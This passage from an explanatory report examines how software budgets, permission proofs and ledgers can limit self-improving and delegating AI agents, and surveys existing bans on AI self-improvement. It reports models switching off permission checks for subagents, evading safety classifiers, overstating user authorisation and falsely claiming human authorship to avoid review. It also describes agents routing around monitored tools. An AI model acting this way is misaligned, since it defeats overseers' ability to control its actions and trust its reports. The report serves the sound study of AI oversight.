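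Wang's design, Progressive Risk Vesting, gives all the agents a shared budget for the risk of irreversible harm. Subagents can explore freely inside a sandbox where such harm is impossible. When one asks to do something that could cause it, such as changing a live website, a separate program estimates the risk and deducts it from the budget, or refuses the request if too little is left.

Let δ be the whole budget and aᵢ the amount deducted for the i-th approved action. Each deduction must be at least as large as the real chance of harm, given everything known when the program approves the action. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so

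P(any harm) ≤ a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + … ≤ δ

If the budget is 5% and each action deducts 1%, the agents can take five actions in total. The bound holds for any number of subagents, even if their failures are connected.

The deductions are hard to get right. Suppose half of all proposed actions are harmless and half have a 2% chance of harm. A monitor that estimates 1% for each is right on average. But a parent agent might pass on only the difficult cases, which are the risky ones. Five actions would then deduct 5% from the budget, while the real risk could be as high as 10%. Wang doesn't show how to produce estimates that remain correct after this kind of selection.

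Wang also simulated a parent that could start several candidate subagents and pick the best-looking one. When the software deducted a 1% risk as each candidate started, the parent could start at most five. When it deducted the risk only for the chosen candidate, the parent could start any number, and 14 was best, improving the average result by 5.75%. This is an argument against a flat ban on subagents. It also shows that a risk budget doesn't limit effort, because sandboxed subagents use none of the budget. Wang therefore calls for separate limits on computing.

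A mathematical model in the same paper shows why the right to act matters more than the number of agents. Each agent with this right starts some subagents, and a share of them receive the right too. The outcome depends on how many such subagents each one has on average:

| Average number of subagents that gain the right to act | Chance of any harm if each agent has a 0.5% chance of causing it | The same if each has a 0.001% chance |
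|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.23% | 0.0025% |
| 1 | 9.68% | about 0.45% |
| 1.4 | 51.86% | 51.10% |

In the last row, making each agent 500 times safer barely helps. The family of agents has a 51.10% chance of growing forever, and an endless family eventually causes harm even if each agent is very unlikely to. An agent can start three subagents and stay below the threshold of 1 as long as fewer than a third of them, on average, gain the right to act. The model assumes unlimited nesting and independent failures, so its numbers don't describe any real system. A cap on nesting prevents endless growth but doesn't by itself guarantee a particular level of risk.

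### Proofs and experiments

Most of the guarantees are proofs about software, and they hold whatever the model tries to do, as long as their assumptions are true. The experiments with real models mostly measured things other than these guarantees.

| Design | What the proofs cover | Tests without a live model | Tests with real models or agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded Agents | Reach along one chain of delegations, and forbidden combinations | 99 scripted chains of delegation | Attacks and ordinary tasks in simulated workplaces |
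| L3M | Permissions down a tree of agents, and fuel for one round of lending | The computer checks the proofs | 37 command-line tasks |
| Progressive Risk Vesting | The total chance of harm, if every estimate is valid | Simulations | None |
| Zhu and Wang's ledger | Spending and permissions across versions | 32 scripted decisions, replayed in two set-ups | Modified code from two self-changing systems |

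The L3M proofs are about the code that actually runs, but they have gaps. The fuel proof covers a parent lending to several children at once, as when the orchestrator starts A, B and C. It doesn't yet cover later loans and returns, such as the 3,000 tokens that go back to A. The simplest version of the permissions claim is false, because a child also gets access to some of its parent's own files and messages that the parent's recorded grant doesn't list. Eisenach and colleagues proved a version that allows for this extra access, but it no longer applies once a person changes a grant by hand.

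Eisenach and colleagues used real models to measure how much work agents can do under the limits. Claude Opus 5 attempted each of the 37 tasks three times. It solved 41.7% of them with a command line and no review, and 27.0% with only tools whose effects the software can undo or has limited in advance. They describe this as about two thirds of the work, but successful attempts fell from 34 to 18, which is a little over half as many. Claude Code, with its permission checks switched off, solved 59.5%, a gap they attribute mainly to their system being untuned.

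Muruaga tested the software on its own by assuming an attacker had already taken over the model. In 609 pairings of a task and an attack, the test inserted the attacker's action after the agent's first legitimate step. The software stopped every attempt to send data or money out, which had succeeded in 75–100% of cases without it, depending on the attack. It also cut the success rate of manipulation, such as adding a false calendar entry, from 90.5% to 12.1%. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 points if a simulated person could approve sensitive actions.

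These tests show that the software can control one agent's actions. The evidence about delegation comes from the 99 scripted chains, which were two to eight delegations long and all gave the expected result. Blocking forbidden combinations also depends on having a complete list of them. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list in another benchmark, the success rate of data theft attempts rose from 0% to 39.9%.

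Zhu and Wang's ledger gave the expected answer on all 32 decisions in both set-ups, and did so again when they wrapped it around a real agent whose editing tool the Darwin Gödel Machine had changed. However, their prototype doesn't verify who is sending a request, and the proofs apply only to deployments that do.

### What the ledger can't see

All these designs assume that every action that matters passes through the checking software. An agent that can write and run code may find a way past it. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives an example in which an agent writes a small function that sends email directly instead of using the company's monitored email tool. Any rule attached to that tool then has no effect, because the tool never runs. L3M reduces this risk by restricting what an agent's programs can do, but its proofs don't cover an agent with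 an unrestricted command line.

The ledger also needs protection. *AESP* (Jian Sheng Wang, 2026), a protocol for agents that make payments, keeps the spending records in storage that the agent can't write to. According to the paper, the guarantee is void if an agent can reach the payment-signing functions without going through the policy check.

Work done outside the system may not be counted either. If the catalogue agent sends its records to another company's agents, the library's ledger records one upload but not the tokens those agents use. The conservation rule also only works for agents with a common parent, which the ExploitGym agents didn't have. A shared budget for the whole evaluation would have limited their total use.

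A subagent can also inherit a rule without the information needed to check it. In *SARC*, Besanson (2026) proposes turning legal and company rules into checks before, during and after each action, and passing them on to subagents. But some rules depend on what other agents have done. Kaptein and colleagues describe a bank that must keep its advisers' confidential information away from its traders. An advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then gives a task to a trading agent. Each stays within its own permissions, so only someone who can see what both have done would notice the breach. Similarly, a subagent that must not send email after anyone on the job has read borrowers' records can't tell from its own history whether anyone has.

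Muruaga's software keeps one history for the whole session, which solves this problem for agents within that session. But it allowed a test attack that read data in one session and sent it out in another.

Even a complete check enforces only the rules that people wrote. In Besanson's simulated purchasing task, agents broke no hard rules when the checks were exact, but when the checks made mistakes, violations rose with the error rate. Besanson points out that if a check doesn't cover some kind of harmful action, the system will correctly enforce the wrong rule.

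A budget doesn't fix the purpose of the work either. Muruaga comes closest by having the person who starts a session declare its objective, along with the resources and kinds of action it needs. The software compares actions with those lists, so it can't tell apart two actions of the same kind. Of the 18 attacks that still succeeded, 14 did so for this reason, mostly by creating a calendar event during a task that also involved writing something. The library's subagent could have the same problem without an attacker. If its instructions are "research what these publishers sell", it can spend all 30,000 tokens reading whole catalogues on sites it may visit and still pass every check.

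## Which bans on AI self-improvement exist, and what would a strict one cost?

Software around an agent can hold it to a budget or a list of permissions, but only if somebody has written the rule, and few people have written one against self-improvement. Such a rule could limit what a system does during a task, what a model will help its users do, or what a developer may build. Early theorists wanted to limit the system itself, but companies and governments have mostly restricted help and development, so a coding agent that edits its own scaffold breaks almost none of the rules now in force.

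### What a system may do

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing agreed on several red lines for AI. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". This covered exact copies and new AI systems at least as capable as the original. The statement has no legal force and sets no penalty.

Current products come close to crossing this line. Claude Code can fork itself in the middle of a job without a person approving that particular copy. A user who turned the feature on has arguably approved every copy in advance, but it is unclear from the statement whether that is enough. The line also covers what a system can do, and an agent that can call its own model from a command line can start a copy even if it never does.

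Mateusz's *Bounded AI might be viable* proposes AI systems with enough ability for one field but too little to cause a catastrophe. Its example, an agent that writes software, is "not allowed to improve upon itself", and self-improvement is on the list of abilities it must not have. The example doesn't define improvement, so it is unclear whether the agent could save a script.

The rules that already work at this level are mostly product settings, such as permission checks, and models occasionally get around them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that internal monitoring caught the model starting subagents with permission checks switched off. The model also worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Such behaviour occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, which could still mean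 almost 100 cases per million, and each time the model was trying to finish the user's task.

### What a model will help with

In June 2026, Anthropic restricted how Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5, could help develop the most advanced language models. The restriction covered work such as building pipelines for the main stage of training, spreading training across many computers, and designing specialised chips.

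At first the restriction was hidden from users. According to the original wording, which Willison quotes, Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make its answers less effective by methods that included changing the prompt and adjusting the model's internal activity. Anthropic justified this by pointing to recent models' ability to speed up their own development. It expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

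Critics objected mainly to the secrecy. Fortune (2026) reported that they felt a tool should either do what users ask or tell them it won't. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called a model that becomes less intelligent without telling him "categorically misaligned", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

Anthropic stopped hiding the safeguard within two days. In a statement that Willison reproduced, it explained that a visible safeguard takes time to make robust because users can probe it. A hidden one could be narrower, which had let the company release the model quickly with few false alarms. Anthropic called this the wrong trade-off and apologised. According to the revised *System Card* for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Claude apps send a flagged request to an Opus model and tell the user. The API blocks the request and gives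 a reason, and developers can choose to have another model answer.

The restriction remains. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists training infrastructure, chip design, and low-level software for certain unusual chips as areas it covers. The safety checks cover everything the model reads, so a file or a search result can trigger them. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* warns developers that harmless machine-learning work can also trigger them. Anthropic still charges for these refusals, even when the model has written nothing, because it measures few false alarms in this category.

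Anthropic's stated reason for this safeguard is that Claude might speed up other developers who build equally risky systems without equally good safeguards. The safeguard isn't a ban on self-improvement, because it doesn't stop Anthropic from using Claude to build the next Claude. It probably wouldn't stop a customer's agent from writing skills or editing its scaffold either, since Anthropic intends it to leave most AI development alone. A flagged request is only refused or sent to a weaker model.

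Jeremy Howard, a cofounder of the research group Fast.ai, thought Anthropic had restricted the wrong people. Fortune quotes his proposal that the company with the best model should agree not to use it for work on frontier AI, while everyone else keeps access. Howard himself doesn't want to slow self-improvement; he was describing what a company should do if it wanted to.

The frontier could still advance under this rule, although he argued that it would stop by definition. A rival could use the best model to build a better one, and would then become the leader and have to stop using its own model this way. The rule would prevent one company from using each of its models to build the next, which might slow progress without stopping it.

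### What a developer may build

OpenAI and Anthropic have each set thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI's wording comes from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and Anthropic's comes from its June system card.

| | OpenAI, "High" | OpenAI, "Critical" | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automated AI research | AI that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams |
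| How the company can tell | No separate test | A superhuman research-scientist agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the 2024 time, sustained for several months | Whether the model can replace research staff, and whether AI has doubled the pace of progress for a sustained period |
| Who decides | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of an internal group and with oversight from a board committee | The same | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer |
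| What follows | Tighter security | OpenAI halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards | Anthropic assesses whether its safeguards keep the risk low |

Only OpenAI's "Critical" threshold resembles a ban, and it could take effect late. One indicator for it is progress at five times the 2024 pace, sustained for "several months." The framework's example of a generation is the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, sped up to four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. If "several months" means three, OpenAI would make 65 weeks of progress at the 2024 pace, or more than three generations, in the 13 weeks before this indicator was met.

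The superhuman research scientist is meant to give an earlier warning. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the framework doesn't explain how such an agent would differ from models already superhuman at narrow tasks. It also objects that OpenAI never defines the safeguards that would let it resume, and that no outside body tested GPT-5.5 for self-improvement. METR later judged GPT-5.6 Sol below the "Critical" level, but didn't consider its own time-horizon figures robust. OpenAI also still decides whether to halt, and would lose money by doing so.

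Anthropic's threshold is lower, a doubling of pace instead of a fivefold increase, but crossing it doesn't automatically stop anything. The company concluded in June that Mythos 5 fell short of it. Mythos 5 didn't seem close to replacing research staff, and its score on a broad index of abilities exceeded the historical trend by about as much as Mythos Preview's had. Anthropic took this as evidence against compounding acceleration.

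The rules on self-copying are weaker. OpenAI's framework describes a model that can survive, replicate and resist shutdown, but treats this as a subject for research and sets no threshold at which development must stop. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI was rewriting the whole framework in August 2026, so its thresholds may change.

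The laws that Anthropic names as applying to it regulate how developers manage risk. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The act's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control, but not self-improvement itself. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to assess the risk of losing control of a model, and the European Commission can fine companies that break the underlying AI Act up to 3% of worldwide turnover. A developer could probably run a self-improving agent under either set of rules if it documented and managed the risks.

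OpenAI called for international standards in September 2026. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes its position that "fully autonomous RSI [recursive self-improvement] is not happening today". OpenAI added that nobody should pursue it until it can be done safely. According to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026), countries would share measures of progress towards self-improvement, and rules on human oversight would trigger an immediate review. But each government would decide whether to adopt the standards, and OpenAI didn't intend them as a system for licensing or approving models.

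Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes a much stricter limit on developers, in which governments would cap the computing power used to train and run AI and security features in the chips would help enforce the caps. He thinks this is feasible because only a handful of companies make the specialised hardware. A cap on running AI would also limit a large group of subagents, which a rule about training alone would not. It wouldn't prevent a small agent from rewriting its scaffold, but it would limit how far the agent could take this.

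### What a strict ban would cost a product

A strict ban on self-improvement by an agent would stop it from starting subagents, saving skills or changing its scaffold. How much would be lost depends on whether people may still make the same improvements by hand.

Banning subagents would probably reduce performance the most, since they nearly doubled the performance of Anthropic's research system. The library could avoid the loss on its catalogue job by starting 20 separate agents itself, but only because the records are easy to divide. The ban would reduce performance less on work that is hard to divide, which Anthropic said in 2025 included most coding.

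Agents would currently lose little performance if they gave up the skills they write for themselves, because skills written by people work almost as well as the best of those. A company could keep most of the benefit by paying people to write skills.

The same is true of scaffolds, since the Darwin Gödel Machine only matched a human-designed agent. The ban would mainly take up engineers' time, and the loss could grow if agents become better than engineers at designing scaffolds. These comparisons come from separate tests with different models, so they can't be combined into a total loss.

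Mateusz argues that bounded systems must be valuable enough to make up for giving up the usual kind of AI. He gives AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as an example of one that already is. It does one job extremely well and doesn't need subagents. A general coding assistant is a harder case, because customers buy it to do whatever task they give it.

### Could a restrained developer stay ahead?

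A developer that gives up AI help with designing AI may also fall behind its rivals. Yudkowsky left open whether any reasonable amount of effort and coordination could still get it to a decisive level of ability first. According to Arbital, that depends on how much self-modification adds and when.

A simple calculation shows why those two quantities matter. Suppose the restrained developer needs T more months to reach the decisive level, and its rival is L months of work behind. The rival uses self-improvement and works s times as fast, so it needs (T + L)/s months. The restrained developer arrives first only if

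T < (T + L)/s, or L > (s − 1) × T

| Rival's speed | Lead needed with 3 months of work left | Lead needed with 12 months of work left |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 0.6 months | 2.4 months |
| 2 times | 3 months | 12 months |
| 5 times | 12 months | 48 months |

A modest speed-up leaves room for restraint, especially near the end of the work. If the rival has reached the doubling that Anthropic looks for, a developer with a year of work left needs a year's lead. At OpenAI's fivefold "Critical" pace, it needs a four-year lead. This calculation assumes that speeds stay constant and neither developer copies the other, and nobody knows the true values.

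Christiano thought a slower path without AI-designed AI could work only if the world coordinated "pretty well", which might happen through political progress or one group suddenly taking over the world. He saw a ban as another way of building inefficient AI and then asking everyone not to build the efficient kind. He thought this was doomed unless the world became convinced that the danger was extraordinarily serious.

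Companies have since shown some restraint without an agreement. *Managing frontier AI risk* says that OpenAI paused internal training and held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model to meet its safety standards, and that its new requirements slow down releases. OpenAI also trains its most advanced models without live internet access. Constantin puts the computing overhead of its new monitoring at about 20%. This is some evidence against Christiano's pessimism, but the pauses were temporary, and each company could end its own.

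OpenAI's argument also supports him. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary from December, the company asked for shared limits because a lab that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors. The proposal didn't specify the first threshold or how to pass it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already called for a slower pace and independent evaluators inside AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly supported Amodei, but InfoCom reported that the industry hadn't agreed on standards for the evaluators.

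The competitive argument is weaker for a task-directed product. A company that sells an agent for library catalogues doesn't need to be the first to reach any level of ability. It could forbid the agent to change itself and still buy better models as they appear. It would compete on price and quality, and could charge customers more for an agent that doesn't change after they test it.

### Asking a person before each lasting change

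A narrower rule would preserve most of the benefits by allowing temporary changes and requiring a person's approval only for those the agent keeps. The agent could also start subagents that share its limits and stop when the job ends. This rule resembles the Beijing red line but doesn't require anyone to approve each temporary copy.

The time approval takes depends on how much people have to review. Suppose the agent that fixes 500 bugs a year and could save 490 hours by improving itself writes five scripts for each bug and proposes one lasting change for every ten bugs. If each review takes 15 minutes, reviewing all 2,500 scripts would take 625 hours, more than the improvement would save. Reviewing only the 50 lasting changes would take 12.5 hours.

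People can also take their time checking a saved change, because the agent doesn't need it to finish the current job. A reviewer can run the old and new versions on the same tasks and restore the old one if something goes wrong. Temporary changes are harder to check, since the job may be over before anyone looks at them. The rule therefore still needs to limit what the agent can do within a job, such as by restricting its permissions.

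The agent must not be able to fake the approval. Anthropic's June system card lists a case in which Claude tried to claim that a human had written its code, to avoid a second review. Mythos 5.1 sometimes overstates what a user has authorised, which would defeat the rule in the same way. The record of approvals therefore has to be stored in software that the agent can't edit, like the ledger that Zhu and Wang designed for new versions of an agent.

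Many small approved changes can also add up to a large one. If each of the 50 lasting changes makes the agent 1% faster, together they make it about 1.64 times as fast (1.01⁵⁰), even though no reviewer saw a large change. The company could compare the agent with its original version after, say, every ten changes and ask for a new decision if the total gain exceeds a set limit.
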